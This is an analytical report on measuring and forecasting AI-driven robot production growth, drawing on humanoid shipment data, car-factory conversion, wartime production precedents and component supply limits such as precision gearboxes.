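# Growth rates of AI-driven robot production that would be destabilising

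## How is the growth of robot production measured, and how fast is it now?

Robots do a small share of the world's manual work, and billions of people still work with their hands. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, where they weld car bodies or load machines, and the most numerous household robots are vacuum cleaners. If artificial intelligence could control a robot as well as a person controls a body, robots could take over much of people's manual work and help build more robots and robot factories. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask how fast the number of robots could grow, how fast the economy's capacity to make physical things could grow with it, and how fast would be too fast for governments, firms and workers to absorb.

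Published figures range from growth slightly faster than today's to a doubling every few months. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about factories, parts and economics, but much of it comes from people using the same name for different quantities.

### Rates and doubling times

The annual growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. At 100% a year the quantity doubles, and at 300% it quadruples rather than triples.

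Economic models mostly use a continuous growth rate g instead, where e^(gt) is the factor by which something has grown after t years. An annual rate r corresponds to a continuous rate of g = ln(1 + r), and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. So a model with g = 0.59 per year describes growth of 80% a year and a doubling time of about 14 months. The annual and continuous rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the gap between them becomes large as growth gets faster.

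| Annual growth rate | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.086 per year | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 0.262 per year | 2.6 years | 3.7 times |
| 100% | 0.693 per year | 1 year | 32 times |
| 300% | 1.386 per year | 6 months | 1,024 times |

World output has lately grown at around 3% a year, and economists usually call growth "explosive" only when it exceeds 30%. The last column shows why it matters so much whether a fast rate lasts. Output of many new products has quadrupled in a year, but very few have kept up that rate for five years.

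### Production, stock, capacity and GDP

Annual production is the number of robots made in a year, and the stock is the number in existence. The stock changes by the number factories add minus the number owners scrap, so a large stock responds slowly to changes in production. Industrial robots are the best-documented case because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts them every year. It counted 4,664,000 robots at work in 2024 (Evertiq, 2025). For 2025, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 new installations, up 11%, and a stock of 5 million, up 9%. The new robots equalled about 13% of the 2024 stock, and the scrapped ones about 4%. If installations had doubled from their 2024 level instead of rising 11%, the stock would have grown by about 19%.

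The gap between growth in production and growth in the stock of robots can be much wider than that. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, expects shipments of humanoids (robots of roughly human shape and size) to pass 50,000 in 2026, 210% more than in 2025. Humanoid production would roughly triple, but adding 50,000 machines to a stock of 5 million industrial robots would enlarge it by only 1%.

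It is just as easy to mistake flat output for growth. At the end of March, AGIBOT (2026), the Shanghai company that leads the humanoid market, announced its 10,000th robot and said the step from 5,000 had taken only three months. It reached 15,000 on 28 June and described this as a further acceleration (AGIBOT, 2026). By September the total was 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The cumulative total had doubled in about three months and then doubled again in about six, but each step of 5,000 took roughly a quarter, so output was more or less flat.

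The two measures agree under steady exponential growth. If production grows at a continuous rate g and nobody scraps any robots, the stock eventually equals 1/g years of production at the current rate, and grows at the same rate as production. With a six-month doubling time, the stock is about nine months of production and three quarters of all robots are less than a year old, so nobody would yet know how most of them wear. For comparison, the stock of industrial robots is about eight years of production.

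Even "robots made in a year" can mean robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree, AGIBOT's main rival, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its prospectus, as cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Some customers had not yet accepted their machines by the end of the year.

Factory capacity is the number of robots a plant could make in a year at its rated speed. UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoids for factories, reached a capacity of more than 6,000 a year by the end of 2025 and sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year. These figures are not quite comparable, because the capacity is a rate at year's end and the sales cover all twelve months. But Counterpoint Research puts UBTECH's share of world shipments in the first half of 2026 at 4.4%, or just under 1,000 robots, which is about a third of what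 the plant could have made in six months.

Physical output is broader still and includes the steel, machines, buildings and other goods that an economy produces. More robots raise it only if they do useful work. A robot used for trade-fair demonstrations, for example, adds nothing to the supply of steel. Gross domestic product (GDP) differs from both measures because it adds up all goods and services at their prices. If makers sold a million humanoids a year at $20,000 each, sales would total $20 billion, around 0.02% of a world GDP of more than $100 trillion. Humanoid production could therefore rise twentyfold from its 2026 level without visibly changing GDP, at least until the robots' own work began to affect it.

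A boom in physical output would also raise GDP by a smaller percentage. If factories, mines and building sites account for a quarter of GDP, and their output grows by 40% in a year while everything else grows by 2%, GDP rises by 11.5%. Forecasts of 40% growth in physical output and 11.5% growth in GDP can therefore be consistent. The effect on GDP growth may shrink in later years, because goods tend to get cheaper as they become abundant, and cheap goods make up little of the total.

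### The baseline for 2025

Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, has production estimates for five types of robot. The doubling times below come from the trend between 2022 and 2025, and the last column shows the equivalent annual growth.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
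| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |

Newer products are growing faster than older ones, roughly as one would expect. Robot arms are the oldest category, but their growth picked up again in the 2010s, when China's expanding factories ended a long plateau. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

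Denain and Rivière also extrapolated these trends to 2031 and projected about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures appear to be cumulative totals rather than annual output. With a doubling time of 42 months, factories would make about 108 million wheeled robots in 2031, and total production over all years would be close to 593 million.

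Denain and Rivière have the least trust in the most striking figure, the one for humanoids, partly because it starts from a tiny base. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of small household robots, is an extreme case. In autumn 2026 its cumulative output went from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If that total kept doubling every 14 days, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, to more than 600 billion robots. The two totals imply a respectable production rate of about 360 robots a day, but we can infer almost nothing from them about growth.

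The current growth in humanoid shipments is also poor evidence of how fast demand from factories will grow. Most of the current machines cannot do much useful work, so the buyers are largely laboratories and businesses that want something to show. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guide work took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. TechNode (2026) reported another count that put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Both could be right if the second count treats a robot hired for a stage show as commercial. Either way, the market for display robots can saturate long before factories run short of workers, and factory demand could grow quickly after that.

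Counting units also gives very different machines equal weight. PrimeBOT's cheapest models cost 19,999 yuan, about $3,000. UBTECH's 2025 revenue from full-size humanoids and related services averaged about 760,000 yuan per robot, 38 times as much. If cheap household models sell well, the number of humanoids can jump with little change in the total work they can do.

The trend is still informative despite these caveats. Denain and Rivière note that humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage. They also note that makers have so far invested little in automated production lines or their supply chains, which leaves room for improvement once buyers want large numbers. In their projections, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. They regard quadrupeds as the better guide because the base is five times larger and buyers mostly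 want the machines for inspection and security work.

### Deliveries in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots for 2026 differ by a factor of two. For the first half of the year, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, up nearly 300%. IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432%, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. One alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the head of another put China's shipments above 40,000.

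Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "humanoid". Unitree's own total of about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026 counts only two-legged robots, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). But Counterpoint's ranking of humanoid makers includes Galbot, whose newest industrial model runs on wheels.

The disagreement matters less for growth rates, provided each firm counts the same way in both years. The increases that Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint and IDC found correspond to doubling times of 6.3, 6 and 5 months, which are close to the Epoch trend even though the levels differ. But growth rates calculated from two different counts are unreliable. For example, an earlier report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400. Comparing that with the 40,000 for half of 2026 would suggest that production was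 running at more than five times the previous year's pace. 廖 warned that the two figures are not comparable, because neither report disclosed how it counted.

Forecasts have the same problem. Morgan Stanley expects sales of around 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), while the Chinese authorities expect the country to make more than 100,000.

The newest figures, from early December, suggest growth may have slowed. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, which brings the total for the first nine months to more than 38,000. The rise from an average of about 11,000 per quarter in the first half implies a doubling time of around eight months, already close to the nine months that Denain and Rivière tentatively projected for the end of 2027. One quarter is weak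 evidence, however, and sales may follow a seasonal pattern that is not yet known. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the total for 2025.

The growth was also uneven, with UBTECH supplying more than half of the world's increase in the third quarter. Its share of that quarter works out at about 3,200 robots, up from fewer than 500 a quarter, helped by a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. AGIBOT's share works out at about 4,600, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi told ITHome that deployments in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Qi expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

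Installations of industrial robots grew by 11% in 2025, almost entirely because of China, where they rose by 20% to 354,000. IFR, the industry's own forecaster, so far sees no sign of a break in the trend. It forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. Shipments of professional service robots, such as those that carry goods around warehouses or clean hospitals, are growing faster. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) puts them at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%.

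### Announced capacity

Companies plan to make far more robots than they now deliver. Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that it would make 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year in the US state of Georgia by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. By September the factory was still only planned, but Hyundai had opened a training centre where Atlas was learning to sort car parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. Boston Dynamics did not expect the robot to assemble parts before about 2030. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) adds that the group intends to put about 25,000 of the robots on its own production lines over the next few years. The planned factory could make that many in ten months, so Hyundai would soon need outside customers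 to keep it busy.

Tesla's plans are far larger. It began making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026, on a line designed to make one million a year, and it is building a second line in Texas with a projected output of ten million a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) converts this to 1.04 million a year and stresses that it is a target. That would be about 16 times the rate at which all manufacturers combined shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025.

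Tesla has not disclosed how many Optimus robots it makes now. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that the company left the capacity entry for Optimus blank in its third-quarter report. Musk told investors that output would climb very slowly at first. The earliest robots will not go to customers. Tesla wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them for what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and produce training data, and it expects to start delivering to other companies only around the end of 2027. For about a year, then, Tesla could add thousands of humanoids to the world's production that a count of sales would miss.

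The plans are good evidence that large firms are prepared to spend money on robot factories, but only weak evidence of how many robots those factories will produce. Tesla's Optimus line at Fremont will be an early test. It occupies floor space where Tesla built Model S and Model X cars until May 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla calls the line the hardest it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed.

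## How many robots could converted car factories make, and how soon?

The Fremont line is also the first large test of turning a car factory into a robot factory. The world's carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, and their plants already have floor space, power and trained workers. If all these plants switched to humanoids, published figures imply they would make between 80 million and about a billion robots a year. Past conversions suggest that a plant can make its first products within a year of the decision to convert, but needs two or three years to reach full output.

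### What conversion involves

A converted factory keeps its building but little of what was inside. After the last cars left Fremont in early May, Tesla stripped out the old assembly line in 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory*. Heavy machines broke up the concrete service channels in the floor while workers removed robots and conveyors, according to the Polish report *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X*.

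Tesla then had to install new tooling. It bought some of the equipment in Germany and added dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints) and other components. 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026) puts the whole refit at about four months. It appeared on 2 July, two months after the last cars, so the four months must include either earlier preparation or later work. Tesla announced the start of production on 21 October, five and a half months after the last cars and about two months later than the date forecast in the Polish report.

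Engineers also have to qualify new machines by running them until they produce acceptable parts every time. Denain and Rivière think that qualifying machines, developing the production process and training staff are together a bigger part of making a factory than constructing the building.

Finally, the plant needs suppliers. Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and Musk told investors that output will depend on whichever is in shortest supply, as 易 reports. Tesla has largely settled the design of the robot's electromechanical systems except the hands, which still need custom gears, structural work and better long-term reliability.

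American carmakers went through the same steps in 1942. According to an EBSCO reference article, much of the public expected the switch to military production to be as quick and easy as it had been in the First World War, but the industry's shrewder executives knew that retooling would stop production for months.

### Two wartime plants from order to full output

General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division is the best-documented case for this purpose because it converted five existing plants on the US East Coast. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the aircraft maker Grumman lacked the facilities to build enough Wildcat fighters for the US Navy while also developing their successor. General Motors had idle plants after the government ordered cuts in car production in December 1941.

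According to the Wikipedia article *Eastern Aircraft Division*, General Motors set up the division on 21 January 1942. The Navy sent a letter of intent for Grumman's Avenger torpedo bomber on 5 February and signed contracts for both aircraft in late March. A plant in Trenton, New Jersey, that had made door handles and window cranks became the Avenger's final assembly plant. Two car-body plants supplied the wings, front fuselage and tail section, and a former battery plant made wiring, tubing and hydraulics.

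The conversion took much more than new machines. At Linden, where the division built the Wildcat, builders raised the roof by 26 feet (about 8 metres), and both assembly plants got their own airfield. Grumman did not have the detailed drawings that car engineers were used to, so Eastern's staff drew full-scale plans from the physical parts. Every welder had to qualify with the Navy. Grumman also refused to share its suppliers and told General Motors to find its own. By the end of 1942 the division employed 22,848 people, twice the five plants' previous peak.

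The first aircraft came out quickly, but they were little evidence that the production lines were ready. Linden's first Wildcat flew on 31 August 1942, after more than two months of stripping and rearranging the plant. General Aviation News (2020) calls it essentially a hand-built prototype, and workers were starting production while demolition continued around them. The first Avenger followed in November, and Eastern assembled it from parts supplied by Grumman.

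Ford's more famous Willow Run plant in Michigan is a useful comparison because it was a new factory built on farmland. Construction began in March 1941, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an illustrated history from The Henry Ford museum. Swopes dates the first complete B-24 bomber to 15 May 1942, but Ford finished only 56 in all of 1942. The table's month counts start at the letter of intent for Trenton and at the start of construction for Willow Run.

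| Plant | Month | Months since start | Aircraft made that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton (converted) | November 1942 | 9 | 1 |
| Trenton | June 1943 | 16 | 75 |
| Trenton | November 1943 | 21 | 215 |
| Trenton | March 1945 | 37 | 400 |
| Willow Run (new) | January 1943 | 22 | 37 |
| Willow Run | April 1943 | 25 | 146 |
| Willow Run | April 1944 | 37 | 453 |

Both plants took 37 months to reach their highest monthly output. (For Willow Run, History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* gives a slightly lower peak of 428, in August 1944.) The B-24 was a much larger, four-engined aircraft, so the plants are not strictly comparable, but Trenton's existing building seems to have saved months rather than years. Most of the time went on tooling, training, getting parts and fixing problems, which a new factory also has to do.

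Output at both plants rose slowly, then very fast, then slowly again. Between June and November 1943, Trenton's monthly output doubled about every three months. Over the next 16 months it did not quite double, partly because the Navy was by then getting Avengers as fast as it needed them. If the 1943 growth rate had continued, Trenton would have been making more than 6,000 aircraft a month by March 1945. Output at a car factory converted to make robots could easily follow the same pattern, and a year of very fast growth there would mostly reflect the line filling up to its designed capacity.

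Design changes were Ford's worst problem. Its methods depended on a fixed design, so every change the government made to the bomber required slow, expensive alterations to the line. The Henry Ford recounts that critics called the plant "Will it Run" and that Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited twice. Humanoid makers will probably have similar trouble. Tesla says its current process is good enough for a commercial robot, as Infobae reports, but it also expects to keep changing the hardware, and altering a line built to make a million robots a year is expensive.

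Some later gains needed no new buildings. At the San Diego plant of Consolidated, which designed the B-24, the labour needed for one bomber fell from 24,800 hours at the start of 1943 to 14,500 a year later, according to History of War. The same workforce could therefore build 1.7 times as many bombers.

In some ways Eastern had an easier start than a robot maker would have today. It copied an aircraft that already worked, and Grumman sent complete examples and ten more that workers could take apart and reassemble for practice. The Wildcat had 10,963 parts, about as many as Optimus, but Grumman already knew how to make all of them. Tesla is designing the robot, its production process and its supply chain at the same time.

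### How much demand shocks sped up production

Denain and Rivière studied the growth of whole industries, rather than single plants, in six cases where war caused a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in demand). For each case, they estimated the factor by which annual production grew before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. "Acceleration" is the growth factor after the shock divided by the factor before it.

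| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x a year | 2.8x a year | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
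| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber and FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) fall outside that range. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government funding. The drone figure looks surprisingly low, given that FPV production grew from artisan workshops to more than two million a year. It may include many drones unrelated to the war.

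Denain and Rivière then apply the range to robots. Quadruped production doubles every 10 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3, each year. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold, which means production doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.2 months, or about 7.1. Multiplying by 2.2 instead gives 5.1-fold growth and a doubling time of 5.1 months. They round this to 5 to 8 months. For mature products they give 10 to 16 months, though the range is wider for robotic arms, the slowest-growing type. The same steps shorten the doubling time for arms from 98 months to between 9.5 and 20.

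The result depends heavily on which measure of growth is multiplied. Continuous growth rates are an equally natural choice, and the shock raised the rate for US fighter production 4.6-fold, from 0.22 to 1.03 per year. Applied to quadrupeds, the same factor would give a doubling time of about two months, far shorter than that of any product in the table. A more cautious approach could ignore the acceleration and use only the growth that followed each shock. The doubling times then run from 5.4 to 30 months, all longer than the 5.1 months at the fast end of the range for quadrupeds.

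Denain and Rivière also considered a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. Three years of accelerated growth would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. They think the lower part of that range, or less, is more likely, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Two years of growth at the same rates would bring production to between 2.5 and 6 million a year. This is close to their judgement that 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively.

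Wartime production could be either an optimistic or a pessimistic model for robots. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies could raise more money and would have stronger reasons to remove bottlenecks. But a wartime government can order whole industries to change what they make. General Motors converted its plants after the US government had restricted its main business, whereas a carmaker today would have to give up sales of profitable cars to make robots that might not sell. In several of the wartime cases, production also collapsed as soon as demand ended, which is a risk that a company investing its own money has to consider.

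### Converting a plant or building a new one

In the United States, carmakers can retool a full assembly plant in 6 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. Ford's plant in Louisville, which covers 3 million square feet, took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. Building a new plant takes more than two years in most Western countries. In China it usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from breaking ground to trial production in 8 months.

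Conversion therefore matters most in the West, where it saves well over a year. With output doubling every nine months, a plant that opens 16 months earlier starts when the industry is less than a third as large. In China, which already makes most of the world's humanoids, conversion seems to save little or no time. Widespread conversion would help Western manufacturers keep up, but it would probably not speed up the world's fastest producers.

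All these times end when a line makes its first product, and the wartime plants needed at least another year to produce in quantity. Louisville also switched only from one kind of car to another. Workers switching from cars to humanoids would have more to learn, so 6 to 10 months looks like a minimum for robots.

Making humanoids by the million would take fewer factories than one might expect. Denain and Rivière estimate that 10 million a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They expect that building those factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them is uncertain. Agility Robotics, a US humanoid maker, plans to employ 500 people at its 70,000-square-foot plant, RoboFab. With the same number of workers per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would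 require almost 800,000 people. Large plants normally need fewer people per unit than small ones, but nobody has yet run a large humanoid plant.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

The best-known estimate of what the whole car industry could do comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, and it is based on weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at about 1,500 kg each, which is 135 billion kg of product.
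2. If factories can make half as much robot as car by weight, they could produce 67.5 billion kg of robots.
3. At 80 kg per robot, that is about 840 million robots, or roughly a billion a year.

Todd thinks carmakers could reach this level in perhaps under five years if the financial incentives were enormous and robots could do people's jobs. He presents the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks people who know manufacturing to correct it. He also warns that another input, such as a particular sensor, might run short.

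Estimating from floor space gives a much lower answer. Denain and Rivière put the output of car factories at about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. For humanoids, they start from RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots a year and assume the plant will achieve 60% of it, or 0.09 robots per square foot. They do not apply these figures to the whole car industry, but at 0.1 vehicles per square foot, making 90 million cars a year takes 900 million square feet. The same floor space would produce about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's total.

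The estimates differ because they assume different limits on a factory's output. If the limit is weight, a factory could make nearly 19 robots in place of each car, or about 9 after Todd's 50% allowance for conversion efficiency. If the limit is floor space, it could make only about 0.9, which corresponds to a conversion efficiency of about 5%.

There are two good reasons to distrust the weight method. First, much of a car's weight is sheet steel and large castings, which presses and foundries can shape quickly, while an 80 kg humanoid contains dozens of motors, gears and sensors that must each be precisely made, fitted and tested. Second, most of the work on a car happens outside the assembly plant, so a weight-based estimate holds only if steelworks, foundries and parts makers can convert too. When readers on the forum LessWrong made similar points, Todd agreed that a factor of two for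 the extra processing was reasonable and should have been in the estimate.

But the floor-space method is also weakly supported, because it relies on a small, early factory that has not met its target. RoboFab makes about 150 to 500 robots a year. At that output per unit of floor space, all the world's car plants would make only 2 to 6 million humanoids a year. However, a mature plant could do much better than RoboFab's target, since a humanoid is far smaller than a car and should need smaller workstations.

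Tesla plans a ratio close to Todd's. It used to rate the Model S and Model X line at Fremont at about 100,000 cars a year, and it designed the Optimus line in the same part of the factory for a million robots a year, or ten robots for every car. At RoboFab's density, Tesla would need those 20 giant factories to produce what it plans to make at its single Texas site. Todd's estimate will look much more plausible if Fremont ever runs near its designed rate, but the line there has just started and is the only physical evidence so far.

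Carmakers would also keep some capacity for cars, because people would still want them. Converting car plants was contentious even during the war. Walter Reuther, a leader of the US car workers' union, campaigned for car plants to build aircraft, but the original plan covered only idle capacity, according to a press article in *Debate; Reuther Plan*. Todd argued that even half the plants could make half a billion robots a year. Also allowing for the extra processing reduces this weight-based figure to around 200 million. By floor space, half the plants would make about 40 million.

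Even 40 million a year would be about 600 times the rate of humanoid shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Factory space is therefore unlikely to stop production from reaching tens of millions a year. To make 10 million humanoids a year at the lower density, companies would need to convert only about one car factory in eight.

The five-year timetable is harder to defend than the factory space. Output would have to multiply by 6.9 every year, doubling every 4.3 months, to go from the third-quarter rate of about 64,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years. Nothing in Denain and Rivière's table grew that fast. Reaching 80 million a year in the same time would require output to multiply by 4.2 every year. US tank production grew slightly faster than that after the shock, but robot production would have to sustain its growth for longer than the United States was at war.

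Todd also considered how fast robot production could grow if car factories turned out to be unsuitable. In many years Tesla more than doubled its car production, but even if robot production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound. At that rate it would take 44 years. The case for a fast increase in robot numbers therefore depends mostly on using existing plants, at least until robots help to build factories.

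Once the suitable car plants have been converted, however, further growth has to come from using the same floor space better or from building new factories. Every converted line also stops making cars, so robot production could rise several hundredfold while total manufacturing output stayed roughly the same, until the robots' own work started to add to it.

### Faster guesses

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Todd on LessWrong with two guesses. The slower one assumes that people run everything but treat humanoids as the key to winning a world war. Kokotajlo guessed that production would then grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He based this on his impression that US combat aircraft output grew tenfold in one or two years early in World War II, then roughly doubled each year.

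The wartime record does not support five years of tenfold annual growth. American factories made fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939, and output doubled in each of the next three years, according to GlobalSecurity's *World War II*. That is eightfold growth in three years, whereas tenfold annual growth would have been a thousandfold. Todd agreed with the general comparison but noted that wartime production had not quite kept up a tenfold rate for five years. He also thought that profit margins might at first be 90 to 99%, a huge incentive, though governments had probably coordinated industry better in the war than markets would now.

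A single year of tenfold growth is much easier to believe. Willow Run went from 56 bombers in 1942 to about 1,260 in 1943 because it started from almost nothing. Humanoid production is still so small that one large factory could have a similar effect on world output, as Fremont would if Tesla met its target for the end of 2027. Repeating the tenfold increase would then take about ten lines like Fremont's the next year and a hundred the year after.

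Kokotajlo's faster guess assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at practically everything, directs the whole effort and that governments waive regulations. It might study decades of data from carmakers and robotics firms, produce a design and a refitting plan in a week, and have factories making a million robots a year six months later. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of the superintelligence's arrival. From a start of 10,000, that means doubling every 22 days.

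Kokotajlo pointed out that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical limits and depend on human engineers. The argument is that a superintelligence should have at least as large an advantage over SpaceX as SpaceX has over Blue Origin. Todd found a further fivefold speed-up plausible, and the original post gave a guess of 2 to 10 times the fastest historical pace.

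Better management would have helped at Willow Run and Trenton, where missing drawings, design changes and untrained workers caused many of the delays, but it is less clear that it could shorten the physical steps as much. Tesla needed 46 days just to clear the floor at Fremont, about twice the doubling time in Kokotajlo's scenario. A superintelligence could order many conversions at once, so the delay would apply only at the start, but someone would still have to make all the new tooling. The SpaceX comparison is also about how fast firms develop rockets, which is a different problem from equipping thousands of factories in the same year.

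### Do suppliers set the pace?

A reader of Todd's post raised a different objection, that the assembly hall is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on a region of firms that make motors, pumps, seats and gauges, and those firms depend on further layers of suppliers. When one of them stops delivering, the plant stops. The reader also argued that electric cars are simple to assemble and tolerate small errors, while a humanoid with many precise joints is closer to a surgical robot or a chip-making machine, which skilled workers still build largely by hand. Each robot would also need time for calibration and testing. The reader expected the step from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

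Kokotajlo took almost the opposite view of the technology. Cars and humanoids both use batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. A humanoid plant doesn't need the giant casting presses that some carmakers use. The first useful robots could be fairly crude, with thick fingers, slow movements and a working life of a year, as long as the software was good enough.

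Early evidence from Fremont supports the reader's view that supplying parts is harder than converting the factory. Tesla cleared and refitted the space within months but is still building up its supply chain. The world's present output of precision gears would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, so converting assembly plants alone would leave most of those plants short of parts.

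Todd did not dispute that parts could become the constraint. In the LessWrong discussion, Todd mentioned a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times current world lithium production, and asked for more work on such limits.

Twenty years nevertheless looks too long if demand is urgent. The United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. Eastern Aircraft had to find new subcontractors for two unfamiliar aircraft, but it was making 215 Avengers a month within two years of the Navy's letter, partly because it converted parts factories as well as assembly plants. Its battery works, for example, switched to making wiring and hydraulics. Tesla is doing something similar by putting its own actuator and battery lines inside Fremont.

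## Which parts would limit a rapid increase?

The precision gearbox is the part most likely to limit humanoid production. Suppliers now make enough gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and if demand surged, they could probably make enough for several million a year within three years. Magnets and chips are less scarce relative to what robots need, but a few countries and companies control the supply, so a trade dispute could stop production in one country while it continued in another.

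### How to calculate a component ceiling

A component ceiling is the number of robots that manufacturers could build in a year if they bought the world's entire output of one part. It equals the part's annual output divided by the number of those parts in each robot. The part with the lowest ceiling limits how many robots can be built.

Denain and Rivière estimate that reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, would limit humanoid production the most. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force). A reducer trades speed for torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The fairly basic humanoid in their parts list needs six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. World output of planetary reducers is about 3 million a year, enough for at most 3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

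Suppliers make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. These are common in elbows, and each robot needs four, so the supply is enough for about 500,000 robots. Suppliers also make about 12 million strain-wave gears, a compact type that fits wrists and fingers, which is enough for a million humanoids.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Raise torque in load-bearing joints | 500,000 | 750,000 |
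| Cycloidal reducers | Raise torque, often in elbows | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave gears | Raise torque in tight spaces | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure the force at a joint | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push or pull | 1,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws and lead screws | Do the same for lighter loads | 2,500,000 each | – |
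| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

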